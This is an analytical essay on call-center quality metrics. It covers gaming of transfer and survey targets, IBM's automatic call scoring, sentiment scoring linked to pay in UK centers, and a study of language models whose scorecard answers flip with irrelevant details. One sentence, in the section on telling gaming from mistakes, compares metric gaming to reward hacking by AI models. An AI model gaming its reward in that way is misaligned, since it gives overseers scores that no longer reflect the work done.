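
The rules don't quite encourage that. Suppose a handler would earn ten bonus points by ending a difficult call now. Transferring it scores 80 + 10 − 20 = 70. If the handler continues until the bonus runs out, the call scores 80 if they solve the problem and 60 if they still have to transfer it. If the probability of solving it is p, the expected score is 60 + 20p, so continuing is better whenever p is above one half. Extra time doesn't affect the score once the bonus is gone, so a handler who is sure of solving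 the problem eventually never scores worse by keeping the call, even if a specialist could solve it in a fraction of the time.

Hathaway calls the scorecard "pretty effective", and it did reduce transfers. The drop alone doesn't show whether handlers solved the problems on the calls they kept or how long customers spent on the phone.

Hathaway and colleagues also tested how people respond to a transfer penalty when they can work out the best choice. They recruited participants online to handle simulated requests within a fixed time budget. A first attempt took 10 units of time and solved half the requests. For the rest, participants chose between transferring the request and making a second attempt, which always worked but took longer. Each solved request earned 100 points. Some participants also lost 10 points per transfer.

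With no penalty and a second attempt of 25 units, always transferring earns 50 points per 10 units, or 5 per unit, while always continuing earns 100 points per 22.5 units, or about 4.4 per unit. With the penalty and a second attempt of 30 units, always transferring earns 4.5 points per unit and always continuing earns 4. Transferring earns 12.5% more in both cases, but participants transferred 65% of the unsolved requests without the penalty and 55% with it.

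Participants also transferred less often under the penalty when continuing was the better choice (29% of the time, against 36% without it). In a regression that held the payoffs equal, the penalty's effect was 14.4 percentage points across 273 participants. When transferring paid roughly a quarter more, the gap shrank to two points (66% against 68%), presumably because the right choice was easier to see.

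The participants were playing for about $4, with no customer on the line, so the effect may be a different size in a call center. But the experiment suggests that a penalty can discourage transfers by more than its cost justifies. A manager who adds a penalty to stop unnecessary transfers may also stop some useful ones.

### Telling gaming from a mistake

The remedy depends on why a handler is serving customers badly. Someone who hangs up to improve an average is gaming the target. Someone who keeps a difficult call because transferring it would take 20 points off their score is responding sensibly to a bad target, and the company should fix the scorecard before blaming the handler. Someone who avoids transfers even when they would raise the score, as many did in the experiment, has made a mistake and may only need a clearer explanation.

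Comparing handlers who work under the same rules can help managers see whether a behavior comes from the individual or the rules. At the Israeli bank, one person hung up on more than a quarter of callers while another rarely had more than 1% of calls end within ten seconds, so the job didn't force anyone to hang up. At the US bank, transfer rates fell across most of the staff after the scorecard changed, which suggests that the rules had influenced how often they transferred calls. Neither comparison proves intent. Intent matters for discipline, but a score can become misleading without it, as it does in reward hacking by AI models.

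### Which customers answer the survey

Handlers could game a satisfaction survey even though the customer gives the score, for example by asking for top marks or by not offering the survey to an angry caller. Good evidence of how often they do this is hard to find, but there is evidence that customers who answer surveys can differ greatly from those who don't.

*Estimating causal effects of customer satisfaction on downstream metrics* (Orellana, Magga and colleagues, 2024) covers about 214,000 calls to LATAM Airlines over two months of 2023, from customers in Spanish-speaking countries who wanted to change a flight. Three of the five researchers work for the airline. By their count, 25% of the customers who answered the survey called again within 24 hours, compared with 45% for calls with no survey answer.

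The survey therefore missed many of the customers whose calls had probably gone badly. Manipulation by handlers could explain this, but so could frustrated customers hanging up before the survey started. In either case, 67% of respondents said their problem was resolved, and the share among all callers was probably lower.

### Checking "resolved" against repeat calls

It matters who decides whether a contact center has resolved a problem. Some centers may rely on the handler, who may have a target to meet, or on software that marks a case as closed when the call ends. LATAM asked the customer in a survey at the end of the call. Customers have less reason to exaggerate, but they answer before they can find out whether a new booking works.

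The airline could check customers' answers against later calls. It counted any call within 24 hours from the same phone number, customer or family, because people often call back from a different phone. Of the customers who said their problem was resolved, 18% called again, compared with 40% of those who said it wasn't.

Ordinary regression also finds that gap of 22 percentage points. It may understate the effect of resolving a problem, because customers' answers depend partly on their mood and how forgiving they are. To address this, Orellana and colleagues relied on how calls are assigned. Callers get whichever qualified handler is free, which is close to random within a 20-minute window. For each call, they calculated how often the handler's other customers had reported a resolution. They then compared customers who happened to reach handlers with better or worse records.

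By this method, resolving the problem lowers the chance of a repeat call by 66 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives the two estimates as 68% and 21%. It is worded as if going from resolved to unresolved reduced repeat calls, but the results table shows that resolution reduces them.

The larger estimate needs some caution because it assumes that handlers affect repeat calls only by resolving the problem. A good handler might also answer the customer's next question in advance. A drop of 66 points also requires at least 66% of the unresolved calls it describes to lead to another call, far more than the 40% among customers who reported no resolution. Still, handlers with better survey results did get fewer repeat calls, which would be surprising if those results came mostly from asking for good marks.

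Handlers can game repeat calls too. If a center counts only calls within 24 hours, a handler could tell the customer to wait two days before trying again. At LATAM, raising satisfaction from the bottom to the top of the scale lowered repeat calls by an estimated 69 points within 24 hours, 66 within 48 hours and 56 within a week. If the better handlers had mainly been postponing calls, the effect should have faded faster. Repeat calls are also an imperfect check because some people call about something new and others give up without calling again.

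### Social Security's phone chatbot

The same check could be useful when an AI agent answers the phone. The SSA's phone chatbot responds to 74 common questions. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in fiscal year 2025, up from about 300,000 the year before. A former official told KFF Health News that the agency had wanted more time to make sure the automation answered consistently and accurately.

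The inspectors concluded that the agency's published phone figures were accurate and that service had improved. They did describe one error. The agency had been counting the automated system's responses instead of calls, so a single call could count more than once. It corrected this in April 2025.

The agency's published average wait is accurate but misleading. In September 2025 it was 7 minutes, but callers who stayed on hold waited an average of 19. The agency counts people who accept its first offer of a callback as waiting zero minutes, because they are not actively on hold. About 63% of the calls in the average must have been counted this way to bring it down to 7 minutes. Callbacks took an average of 62 minutes to arrive. The published wait would be zero if every caller accepted the first offer, however long the callbacks took.

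The two kinds of waiting can reasonably be separated, because someone expecting a callback can do other things, but the public needs both numbers. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) notes that the agency had stopped publishing callback waits that summer. The Social Security Administration (2025) presented the audit as confirmation that its figures were accurate and its service better. *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) gives a later average of 5.6 minutes. This evidence does not show that anyone chose the definition to make the agency look good.

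In fiscal year 2025, 87% of callers who answered the agency's survey said their issue was resolved on first contact, but callers who dealt only with automation, including the chatbot, could not take the survey. The agency collects opinions about automated service through its website and says it reviews transcripts of automated calls. It could also count how many people call again within a day of using the chatbot, because a caller who gets a useless answer and tries again could otherwise count as two calls handled.

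## IBM's automatic call scoring and the move to scoring every call

Phone records show how long a call lasted and whether the customer called again, but most scorecard questions are about what the call handler said. Software needs a transcript to answer those questions. In 2006, IBM researchers tried answering them from transcripts of calls to the company's own North American help desk, where auditors used a 31-question scorecard.

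In *Automated Quality Monitoring for Call Centers Using Speech and NLP Technologies*, Zweig, Siohan and colleagues (2006) explain that paying someone to listen to a call at least doubles the call's cost, and that most of the calls auditors hear are ordinary. IBM's prototype ranked every call by quality so that auditors could go straight to the best and worst ones.

### How the 2006 system scored a call

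The software first transcribed the call. IBM had trained it on about 300 hours of recordings from a center in Raleigh, North Carolina, but its word error rate on 50 test calls was still 33% to 35%. That rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words people said.

Next, the software searched the transcript for set phrases. The help desk's closing script required handlers to thank customers for calling and ask if they needed anything else before closing the service request. The software counted the script as followed if it found any one of "thank you for calling", "anything else" or "service request".

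The check had to be this lenient because the transcript was so poor. If each word independently had a two-in-three chance of being right, the full eighteen-word script would be transcribed correctly less than once in a thousand calls, while at least one of the three short phrases would be correct about 75% of the time. But the check also lets a handler pass by saying just two words of the script.

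Phrase matching could answer 21 of the 31 questions. The other ten included whether the handler asked pertinent questions and whether the handler used all available resources to solve the problem. Those two relate more closely to the customer's reason for calling.

IBM also built a maximum entropy classifier, a statistical model that estimated the probability that a call was bad, meaning that auditors had placed it in the bottom 20%. IBM trained it on 676 calls that auditors had already scored, using 25 phrases and five general features of the recording, such as the number of hesitations and the longest silence. In effect, each feature multiplies the odds that a call is bad. One call in five is bad, so a random call has odds of 1 to 4. If long silences doubled those odds and frequent hesitations doubled them again, the odds would be even and the probability 50%.

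The final score weighted the classifier at 0.6 and the phrase questions at 0.4. If both run from 0 to 1, with higher meaning better, a call with all the right phrases but many long silences might get 0.9 on the questions and 0.3 from the classifier, for a final score of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54.

### The test on 195 calls

IBM tested the system on 195 other calls that auditors had scored. The table shows how many of the calls in the auditors' best and worst fifths the software also placed in the same fifth.

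| Method | Best fifth | Worst fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20% | 20% |
| Phrase questions | 41% | 30% |
| Classifier | 49% | 36% |
| Both combined | 53% | 44% |

A fifth of the 195 calls is 39, so the combined system found about 17 of the 39 bad calls, compared with about eight expected by chance. This is a real improvement, but the sample is too small to support detailed conclusions. The combined system found only about three more bad calls than the classifier alone.

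The system was most accurate on the calls it ranked worst. When auditors listened to only a small share of calls, over 60% of the calls the system picked were bad, about three times the rate from random selection. When they listened to a fifth of all calls, the advantage fell to 2.2 times. Zweig and colleagues' main claim, that the system tripled the number of bad calls found, therefore applies only when auditors review few calls, as they do in most centers.

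Nobody had scored any of the calls twice, so it is hard to say how close the software came to a human auditor. Its 44% is nearly as good as a person if two auditors would have agreed on only half of the worst fifth, but far behind if they would have agreed on 90%. Some of the software's apparent mistakes may also have been the auditors', as the IRS audits suggest.

Zweig and colleagues conclude that the system could either replace human auditors or make them more efficient, but their results support only the second use. A center that relied on the ranking alone would have missed 22 of the 39 bad calls, because the system did not place them in the worst fifth. The definition of a bad call as one in the bottom 20% is also unsuitable for tracking quality over time, since a fifth of calls will always count as bad, however good they all become.

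### The 2008 follow-up

Two years later, another IBM researcher, Park (2008), tried to judge calls against a fixed pass mark, as auditors do. *Your Call May Be Recorded for Automatic Quality-Control* used 76,460 recordings made over two months at four contact centers of an automotive company. Auditors there wrote 3,989 reports in that time, but Park could match only 387 to a recording.

The transcripts were better, with a word error rate of 26.4%. Callers and handlers were on separate channels, which identified who was speaking. The speaker matters because a caller who says "appreciate" at the end of a call may be thanking the handler for solving the problem, while a handler who says it is probably just being polite. The software used 20 features, including silences of more than five seconds, filler words such as "umm", and whether the caller and handler had arranged a follow-up call.

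A separate classifier answered each scorecard question. Park valued each answer by the percentage of calls with that answer that auditors had rated good, instead of using the company's points. For example, if auditors had rated 80% of calls good when the handler followed the script and 50% when the handler didn't, a "yes" on that question would be worth 80 and a "no" 50. A question therefore counted more if it better predicted the overall result, however important the company thought it was.

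Park trained the system on 310 calls and tested it on the other 77. It classified 56 of them (72.7%) correctly. Auditors had rated 54 of the 77 as good, so a program that labeled every call good would have scored 70%, two calls fewer, and found no bad calls. Park gives this comparison but still calls the result "very promising" for such a small training set.

The same scores were much more useful for ranking calls. Auditors had rated 12 of the 15 lowest-scoring calls as bad. Fifteen calls picked at random would include four or five bad ones, so ranking gave a 2.7-fold improvement.

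These two results fit together if the software ranked calls fairly well but the pass mark was wrong for its scores. If it had failed only those 15 calls and passed the rest, it would have been right on 63 of the 77, or 82%. The company had chosen its pass mark, around 85, for auditors using its own point system. Park's software calculated scores differently, so an 85 from the software didn't necessarily mean the same thing. A center that replaces its auditors with software and keeps the old pass mark could make the same mistake.

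The system did worse on new calls. Two supervisors scored 108 calls from a different period, and the software agreed with their verdicts on 60%. Some of the drop may be due to the test itself. The supervisors had no access to the customer database, so they could not answer nine of the 24 questions, and Park had to scale up their scores to compensate. The software agreed more often with the more experienced supervisor (67%, against 56%), but the two scored different calls and the more experienced one scored only 24, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

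Park also compared the software's scores for all 76,460 calls with the auditors' 3,989 scores, most of which were for calls that Park couldn't match. The software's scores averaged 86.3 and the auditors' 83.5, and both rated about 73% of calls good. Park concludes that the system "simulates human monitoring very well", but this doesn't follow, because a program that passed 73% of calls at random would have the same pass rate. It would also agree with the auditors on about 61% of individual calls, so if the 108 later calls had a similar pass rate, the software did no better on them than the random program would.

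### Saying the phrase to get the point

IBM tested both systems on recordings that human auditors had scored, so the handlers had no reason to choose words that would raise the software's score. They do have a reason once a center uses such software to manage them. A handler can say "anything else" in a second, whether or not the problem is solved, and even "I can't do anything else for you" contains the phrase.

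Suppose 20% of calls are bad, and handlers say the closing phrase on 80% of good calls and 40% of bad ones. Out of 100 calls, 28 lack the phrase, and 12 of those are bad. A missing phrase raises the probability that a call is bad from 20% to 43%, so it helps auditors find bad calls. Now suppose the handlers learn what the software looks for and say the phrase on 95% of calls, good and bad alike. The pass rate for the question rises from 72% to 95%, although no call has improved. Only 20% of the calls without the phrase are now bad, the same as for calls in general, so the question no longer helps auditors find bad calls.

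This is mostly an inference from how phrase matching works, and the evidence that handlers do it is anecdotal. Basic Income Today's *The robots are here, they're working in management*, a repost of a 2020 article by Josh Dzieza of The Verge, mentions a worker who claimed to meet empathy targets just by saying "sorry" a lot. It doesn't name the software or check the claim against any scores.

It also describes an insurance call center that used Cogito, software that prompts handlers during a call. A caller was laughing with joy about the birth of a child, and the software kept prompting the handler to show empathy. The handler, busy filling in forms, kept saying "I'm sorry", which confused the caller. Cogito said its system is highly accurate and that handlers can use their own judgment. The repeated alerts led supervisors to review the call, and they discovered what had happened by listening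 to it. If the software had scored the handler only on responding to its prompts, this call might have scored well.

Some handlers may recite a phrase because they have little choice. In *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*, Salaam told US senators in 2023 that scripts enforced by monitoring software slow handlers down and often recommend the wrong solution. Salaam is an officer of the Communications Workers of America, a union that bargains over these tools, and gives no figures for how often this happens. But following a bad script to avoid discipline isn't gaming in the same sense as saying "sorry" to collect points, so the company should fix the rule first, as with the transfer penalty at the US bank.

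Language models can also check scorecard questions. The models that Mayilvaghanan and colleagues describe must list evidence from the conversation before they answer, so they don't depend on a fixed phrase, but a handler could still try to say things that the models would accept as evidence.

### From choosing calls to scoring them all

Early commercial products mostly chose calls for people to listen to, as IBM's prototype did. In ICMI's *Expert's Angle*, an executive at the outsourcing company ACS said in 2009 that the company's quality analysts had stopped picking calls at random and instead looked at the categories where the software found long calls or signs of poor quality. The software company NICE sold a product that alerted supervisors to particularly challenging calls so that they could evaluate them, according to Speech Technology's *NICE Systems Launches Quality Optimization*.

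The idea of having software issue the score itself already existed. *Method And System For Automatic Quality Evaluation* (Idan, Hassidi and Wasserblat, 2008), a patent application from NICE, describes a method that learns a scoring rule from past calls and uses it to give each new call a total score.

Vendors promoted scoring every call more openly in the 2010s. In 2013, a marketing manager at the software company CallMiner argued in the ICMI article *The Old QA Methodology is Dead* that leading companies were abandoning sampling to "automatically monitor and score 100%" of their calls. The article's complaints about small samples and inconsistent auditors are fair, but scoring every call with one program doesn't remove that program's bias.

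Donna Fluss, a consultant who follows the industry, made a similar case in *Improving Quality Assurance with Speech Analytics*, writing that software could review all the calls and free supervisors to coach handlers instead of "wasting much of their valuable time listening to calls". The purpose of IBM's design had been to get people to listen to the right calls.

Contact centers changed more slowly than the marketing suggests. Fluss's firm strongly supported using speech analytics for quality checks, but Fluss (2017) admitted in *Scouting Report* that the practice "has not caught on". Five years later, *A combined approach to the analysis of speech conversations* (2022) was still proposing software that tags transcripts with keywords to help staff find "problematic" calls to investigate.

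Some centers that adopted automatic scores used them for more than choosing calls to review. Slides from a 2019 webinar by Laroche recommend scoring every interaction automatically and list handlers' pay programs among the uses for the scores. In Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality*, customer service workers in India said some of their employers used automatic call assessments only for coaching, while others fed them directly into performance evaluations. Workers who got the feedback as coaching could ignore it when it didn't fit the call.

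A wrong score does more harm when nobody listens to the call afterwards. Of the 15 calls that Park's software ranked lowest, three were good. An auditor who reviews all 15 will spend some time on those three, but if the scores stand without review, three handlers get a bad mark for a good call. Auditors who hear only flagged calls also never find the bad calls that the software missed. Eleven of the 23 bad calls in Park's test were outside the bottom 15, and a center would need to check some random calls as well to find such calls.

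### What evidence the vendors published

The companies selling these products offered little evidence that the scores were accurate. CallMiner's article says that a financial services client found automatic categories more accurate than manual ones, but it gives no error rate and doesn't explain how anyone decided which category was right. ACS reported that one average site rose to the top for customer satisfaction within two months of focusing on the types of call that scored worst in surveys. Customers do care about that outcome, but the result comes from a single site that ACS chose for the trial, and no figures were published. Fluss, in *Analytics Revolutionizes the QA Process*, cautions that the technology is "not as easy as the vendors make it sound".

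Rajan, Hartsough and colleagues (2022), in *Incorporating Speech Analytics Into a Telephone Survey Quality Program*, describe a pilot at NORC, a US research organization that conducts surveys by phone. The software used a record of which questions had come up in a call to check whether the interviewer had read them properly. The score was the share of those questions that passed the check. Interviewers' scores did not correlate strongly with whether their calls succeeded.

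The scores can still be useful to NORC, because a survey needs everyone to hear the same question even if careful reading doesn't persuade more people to take part. A contact center has less reason to care about exact wording for its own sake, except in legal notices and similar statements. If its phrase scores were unrelated to whether customers got help, it would have little reason to base handlers' pay on them.

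Interviewers who could see their scores and recordings were more likely to get an interview when they reached someone. The slides don't explain how NORC decided who got access, so these interviewers may already have been keener. At the start of a call, 31% of their timed uses of "name is" came within about two seconds, compared with 49% among interviewers without access. Perhaps seeing their scores led them to slow down and introduce themselves more clearly, which would be an improvement that a phrase check could not measure.

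NORC kept its human auditors, but with software checking the wording, they could concentrate on coaching and on skills that depend on the situation, such as persuading a reluctant person to answer.

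## Sentiment scoring and pay in UK call centers

IBM's phrase checks could detect whether a call handler had said "anything else", but not whether the customer was annoyed. Many call centers now use sentiment analysis software, which estimates how positive or negative a conversation was. In the UK, union representatives say the results can affect handlers' pay.

### What the survey measured and what representatives reported

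*AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) describes the two researchers' study of UK telecoms and finance call centers. They surveyed more than 700 workers in November 2025, 81.3% of whom were under constant voice recording. They also interviewed union representatives from eight call centers.

The 81.3% figure is for call recording. Pannini and Benassi say that the recording typically includes sentiment analysis, but they give no separate percentage for it. Workers might not be able to supply one, because they usually know that their calls are recorded but not what software does with the recordings.

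The evidence on pay comes from interviews, in which representatives said that sentiment-related metrics can affect the variable part of a handler's pay by up to 40%. The effect on total pay is much smaller. Someone earning £2,000 a month could lose at most £80 (4%) if £200 of their pay is variable, or £240 (12%) if £600 is. The article doesn't report how large the variable part usually is, or how many of the eight centers link it to sentiment.

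Some workers also reported unexplained drops in their scores after the software was introduced. The workers may have been getting worse, the software may have been making mistakes, or it may score more harshly than supervisors did. Running the software on recordings from before the change would help show whether the workers had got worse, but not whether the software or the supervisors were right.

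Many representatives suspected that the software was sensitive to accents and could put neurodiverse employees at a disadvantage. Both fears are plausible given how sentiment software works, but the interviews can't confirm them because they didn't include a comparison of different groups' scores. Researchers at Observe.AI have measured how names and speaking style affect the scores that language models give.

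### How software scores sentiment

Christl studied such products through vendors' documentation and marketing. Some score the words used, including software from Genesys, a large vendor, which searches a transcript for phrases with positive or negative point values. "Perfect" and "thank you" can add points, while "unacceptable" and "ridiculous" can subtract them. The software scores the handler and the customer separately, then adds the two scores. In one sample report, a call of 3 minutes 24 seconds has −30 for the customer and +27 for the handler, for a total of −3.

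Christl infers that the handler partly calmed an unhappy customer. The total is still negative, and a handler who took a simple order from a cheerful customer could easily score higher. If pay depended on the total, handlers who answer complaints would earn less than those who take orders, however well they did their jobs. Using only the handler's +27 would be fairer, but handlers could raise that number by saying "perfect" more often. Because the scores come from a word list, a handler might also lose points for a good answer such as "I agree, that delay was unacceptable."

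A handler's accent can affect their score because the software can only score words it transcribes correctly. Suppose two handlers each say ten phrases worth three points apiece. If the software recognizes 90% of one handler's phrases and 70% of the other's, they score 27 and 21, and scoring more calls won't close that gap.

Other products analyze the sound of the call. Observe.AI says its software assesses mood from tone of voice, speech rate and volume. Cogito claims to detect more than 200 indicators of emotional state, and calls its score an "objective measure" of how the customer perceived the call. A handler with a naturally flat voice could get a low score from such software even if the customer was happy with the call. One handler told the journalist Josh Dzieza that a system from Voci Technologies, which combines sound and words, kept marking her down for negative emotions. Her managers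 had praised her empathy, and her other metrics were excellent.

In the UK centers, managers and outside developers typically told staff that the software analyzed only the technical content of a conversation, but many representatives doubted this. A center could test the claim by recording someone reading the same script in a cheerful voice and then a flat one. If the transcripts match but the scores differ, the software is using the sound.

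I would want accuracy figures from someone other than the vendor before linking any of this to pay.

Christl, citing several scholars, calls the accuracy of automated emotion assessment "highly questionable" but gives no error rates, and neither do Pannini and Benassi. The Australian helpline model provides an independent figure for a related task, and it did poorly at telling high from low empathy. It was a small research model, so commercial products may do better.

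### Why employers use it

Employers presented the software as more consistent and objective than supervisors, who had judged each handler on a sample of calls. Software can analyze every call, which should give a more accurate average. The extra data also makes it easier to spot recurring problems and work out what training people need.

Scoring every call takes most of the luck out of a handler's average, but it doesn't correct the error if the software consistently misreads an accent. Better training is a good reason to analyze calls, but it doesn't justify linking the results to pay. For example, a center can discover that calls about a new tariff go badly without scoring individual handlers. Handlers also can't learn much from a score they don't understand, and Pannini and Benassi found that unclear criteria left workers unsure why they had lost points or how to improve.

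Going back to scoring by supervisors wouldn't remove the problem of judging tone. *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026) draws on interviews with 34 call center workers in the UK and Greece in 2022 and early 2023. One worker in Greece described feedback that they weren't "very empathic" and needed to speak more quietly. Another said bonuses there depended on performance statistics and two evaluations a week.

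### What appeals reveal about errors

At some of the UK centers, handlers can ask a manager to review a call that the software scored badly, but at others a review is hard to get. Pannini and Benassi found that workers felt less negative about the software where they could challenge scores more easily and a manager could correct them. Appeals may not be the only reason, since a center that offers them may also treat its staff better in other ways. Several of the BT workers Dencik and colleagues interviewed said their experience of monitoring depended largely on their manager's style.

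Appeals also provide evidence about the software's mistakes, but only some of them. Suppose it scores 1,000 calls, of which 800 are good:

| | Software passes | Software fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good calls** | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| **Bad calls** | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| **Total** | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

Handlers appeal half of the 80 undeserved fails and a tenth of the 160 deserved ones, and managers decide every appeal correctly. Of the 56 appeals, 40 (71%) succeed, although the software is wrong about 33% of the calls it fails and 12% of all calls. The success rate is high mainly because handlers are more likely to appeal undeserved fails than deserved ones.

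Nobody appeals the 40 undeserved passes. Before any appeals, the center's pass rate is 76%, below the true rate of 80%. If handlers appealed all 80 undeserved fails and won, it would rise to 84%. A vendor that adjusted the software using only successful appeals would make it more lenient, because every correction turns a fail into a pass.

Appeals are more useful for showing what kinds of mistakes the software makes than how many. A handler can explain that the customer was joking, or was calling some other company ridiculous. If most successful appeals come from one office or concern one type of call, the center knows which scores to check. But a center may get few appeals either because its scores are accurate or because handlers can't see the criteria and don't know what to challenge.

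Scoring every call can also produce more mistakes than managers have time to review. A handler with 400 good calls a month would get 40 undeserved fails if the software failed one good call in ten. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take nearly seven hours, or 100 hours for a team of 15. Pannini and Benassi add that many managers seem to have a limited understanding of how the algorithms work. A manager can judge a call without that knowledge, but will struggle to explain the score or prevent the mistake from recurring.

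Employers can also use correct scores unfairly. An article from the DeGroote School of Business in Canada points out that even top performers make mistakes, so an employer can produce evidence against anyone, and arbitrators often don't see this as targeting. Someone who handles 98% of calls well has about a 90% chance of a clean record on five sampled calls, but will have about ten bad calls in 500. A BT worker told Dencik and colleagues that a contact in human resources had said managers who want to get rid of someone will find a way to do it through the system. An appeal wouldn't help, because reviewing the bad calls would only confirm the scores. To show unfair treatment, the handler would need to know how the manager had treated colleagues with similar records.

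To find undeserved passes, a center has to check calls that nobody has complained about. In the example, an auditor who listened to 100 randomly chosen passes would find about five bad calls, which suggests roughly 40 among all 760. The center could estimate the number of undeserved fails in the same way, from a random sample of all fails, appealed or not. Customer complaints can also help, as they did at the Israeli bank where handlers were hanging up.

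### The law in the EU and the UK

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, such as the sound of their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A score based only on the words in a transcript probably falls outside the ban. The UK representatives could not settle whether the software analyzes tone, and in the EU the answer could decide whether an employer may use it.

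Employers in the EU may still use AI to evaluate workers, but the Act treats such systems as high-risk. It will require human oversight of algorithmic management from December 2027, according to Pannini and Benassi. The UK has no AI-specific legislation.

UK data protection law requires safeguards when software makes a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation on workplace monitoring, says that such decisions could include performance assessment. It also says that a system meant to support managers can amount to automated decision-making if their oversight is only token. If a manager approves every score without listening to any calls, that might therefore not count as meaningful involvement.

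Co-op Legal Services, which advises customers on wills and estates, says its AI is a support tool and not a decision-maker. Bot Mutiny's *Co-op Legal Services Uses an OpenAI Model to Score Probate Calls* (2026) summarizes a Guardian report that the system assesses more than 50 aspects of each call and gives managers pass and fail scores. *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026) reports that a whistleblower called the system "oppressive and dystopian" and that the company rejects this description. Data on how often managers listen to a call before acting on its score, and how often they overrule the software, would be a better guide to its role than the company calling it a support tool.

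The government's consultation on workplace monitoring technologies closed on September 30, 2026. BDBF's *Government launches consultation on regulating workplace monitoring technologies* lists options ranging from guidance to a legal duty to consult workers before introducing certain technologies. *Make Work Pay*, the response from the UK's trade union federation, the TUC, quotes an earlier government pledge that went further, promising negotiation with a view to agreement. In many of the cases Pannini and Benassi studied, employers consulted workers only after deciding to adopt the AI, which left workers little room to influence its effect on pay or discipline.

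## Language models filling in the scorecard: a test on 3,000 calls

UK union representatives suspected that the software scoring their members' calls was sensitive to accents, but they couldn't get the same call scored twice with only the speaker changed. Researchers can run a similar test using transcripts. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues took 3,000 real calls and changed details that shouldn't affect the score, such as the call handler's name or past scores. They then had 18 language models answer scorecard questions about each version and counted how often the answers changed.

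Their employer, Observe.AI, sells this kind of scoring, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem. The models came from Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and others, so the results may not apply to Observe.AI's own product.

### Six questions in thirty wordings

The study's 30 yes-or-no questions, based on real scorecards, are rewordings of six. Four require a judgment about whether the customer had a positive experience and whether the handler avoided helping, listened actively, and matched the customer's tone. The other two ask whether the handler resolved the issue and whether the handler read out private details before the customer had given them.

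Each question came with written criteria. An issue counts as resolved if the handler offers a solution or a full explanation and the customer acknowledges it, even with just "okay" or "thanks". A transcript can't show more than that, but, as with LATAM's customer surveys, the customer's acknowledgment doesn't prove that the solution worked.

Three trained annotators answered each question separately, and the majority answer became the label. The researchers chose calls so that "yes" and "no" were equally common, so always answering "yes" would score 50%. On the unaltered calls, the 18 models averaged 82% and ranged from 66% to 94%, with three above 90%.

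### Counting flips

The researchers altered the calls in three ways. They rewrote some of the handler's lines, for example to change a name or make a request more polite. They inserted phrases that hinted at the handler's ethnicity, religion or disability, such as "Inshallah" or a mention of a screen reader. They also added notes above the transcript giving the handler's job title, past scores or coaching notes, or the customer's status.

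The main measure is the counterfactual flip rate, which compares versions of the same call in pairs and gives the share of pairs that got different answers. If a model scores two versions of each of 100 calls and gives different answers on six calls, the flip rate is 6%. With three versions, each call makes three pairs, and two of them differ if the model answers "yes", "yes" and "no". If this happens on ten of the 100 calls, 20 of 300 pairs differ, so the flip rate is 6.7% even though 10% of the calls got inconsistent answers.

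Averaged over all the tests, the flip rate ranged from 5.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 13.0% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. The table shows the average flip rate across the 18 models for some of the changes. The last column subtracts 3.8 points, the average rate at which answers changed when a model scored the same unaltered call again.

| What changed | Flip rate | Points above rerun rate |
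|---|---|---|
| Name suggesting ethnicity | 6.0% | 2.2 |
| Handler's gender | 6.8% | 3.0 |
| Politeness | 6.9% | 3.1 |
| Strength of expressed empathy | 7.9% | 4.1 |
| Handler's past scores | 9.0% | 5.2 |
| Customer's status | 9.6% | 5.8 |
| Name plus phrases suggesting ethnicity | 9.7% | 5.9 |
| Past coaching notes | 16.4% | 12.6 |

Names alone had little effect, but adding cultural phrases had a larger effect. This is a concern for handlers whose speech reveals their background even when the software is not given a name.

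Coaching notes had by far the largest effect, with a flip rate of 16.4%. The five kinds of note ranged from strong praise to harsh criticism. When a call's answer changes at all across the five versions, between 40% and 60% of the pairs of versions have different answers. If the researchers compared every pair, as their formula requires, between 27% and 41% of calls got at least one different answer.

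### How many flips are noise?

The researchers compared the flip rates with the rerun rates but did not subtract them, which matters a lot for some models. DeepSeek-R1 flipped on 10.9% of pairs but also changed 9.0% of its answers when rerun with nothing changed, so most of its flips may be noise. Claude 4 Sonnet flipped on 5.4% of pairs, about four times its rerun rate of 1.3%.

A model can give different answers to the same input even with its randomness set to zero. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports flip rates of 2.8% and 7.9% for two OpenAI models at that setting.

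Subtracting the rerun rate can also overstate the bias. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the same answer every time it reread the same call, yet its answers differed on 10.6% of the altered pairs. A model like this may be so close to the cutoff between two answers on some calls that any new words in the prompt change its answer. A better baseline would be how often answers change after an edit that everyone agrees is irrelevant.

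The models also gave each handler a coaching score from 0 to 100, where a higher score meant less need for improvement. In one test, the researchers added notes about things like the weather, the handler's computer setup or the phone queue. These notes moved the score by an average of 6.9 points, almost as much as the handler's job title did (8.0) and about twice as much as gender did (3.5).

The researchers repeated the experiment with eight of the models on 1,200 artificial calls. The irrelevant notes flipped 6.9% of answers, past scores 5.5%, and coaching notes 12.3%, so only coaching notes clearly stand out in both sets of calls. However, past scores moved the coaching score by 13.0 points, compared with 5.5 for the irrelevant notes.

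Some of the tests on real calls seem to have used far fewer than 3,000. The flip rates for formality include 1.65%, 4.96% and 12.40% for individual models, which match 2, 6 and 15 flips out of 121 pairs. The accuracy figures for the three best models fit 270, 272 and 274 correct answers out of 292. With 121 pairs, a flip rate of 7% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so small differences between models on a single test could easily be due to chance.

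The ranking of models also differed between the real and artificial calls. Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest flip rate on the real calls, but its average on the artificial ones was 9.8%, the second highest of the eight. A contact center choosing a model would need to repeat the test on its own calls.

A center could also score each call several times and take the majority answer, which removes some noise but not a consistent bias. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), repeated scores of a conversation by the same model agreed almost perfectly (kappa of 0.89 to 0.97), but agreement with human raters was only 0.56 to 0.75. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) describes the same problem in essay scoring, where each model erred consistently in its own direction.

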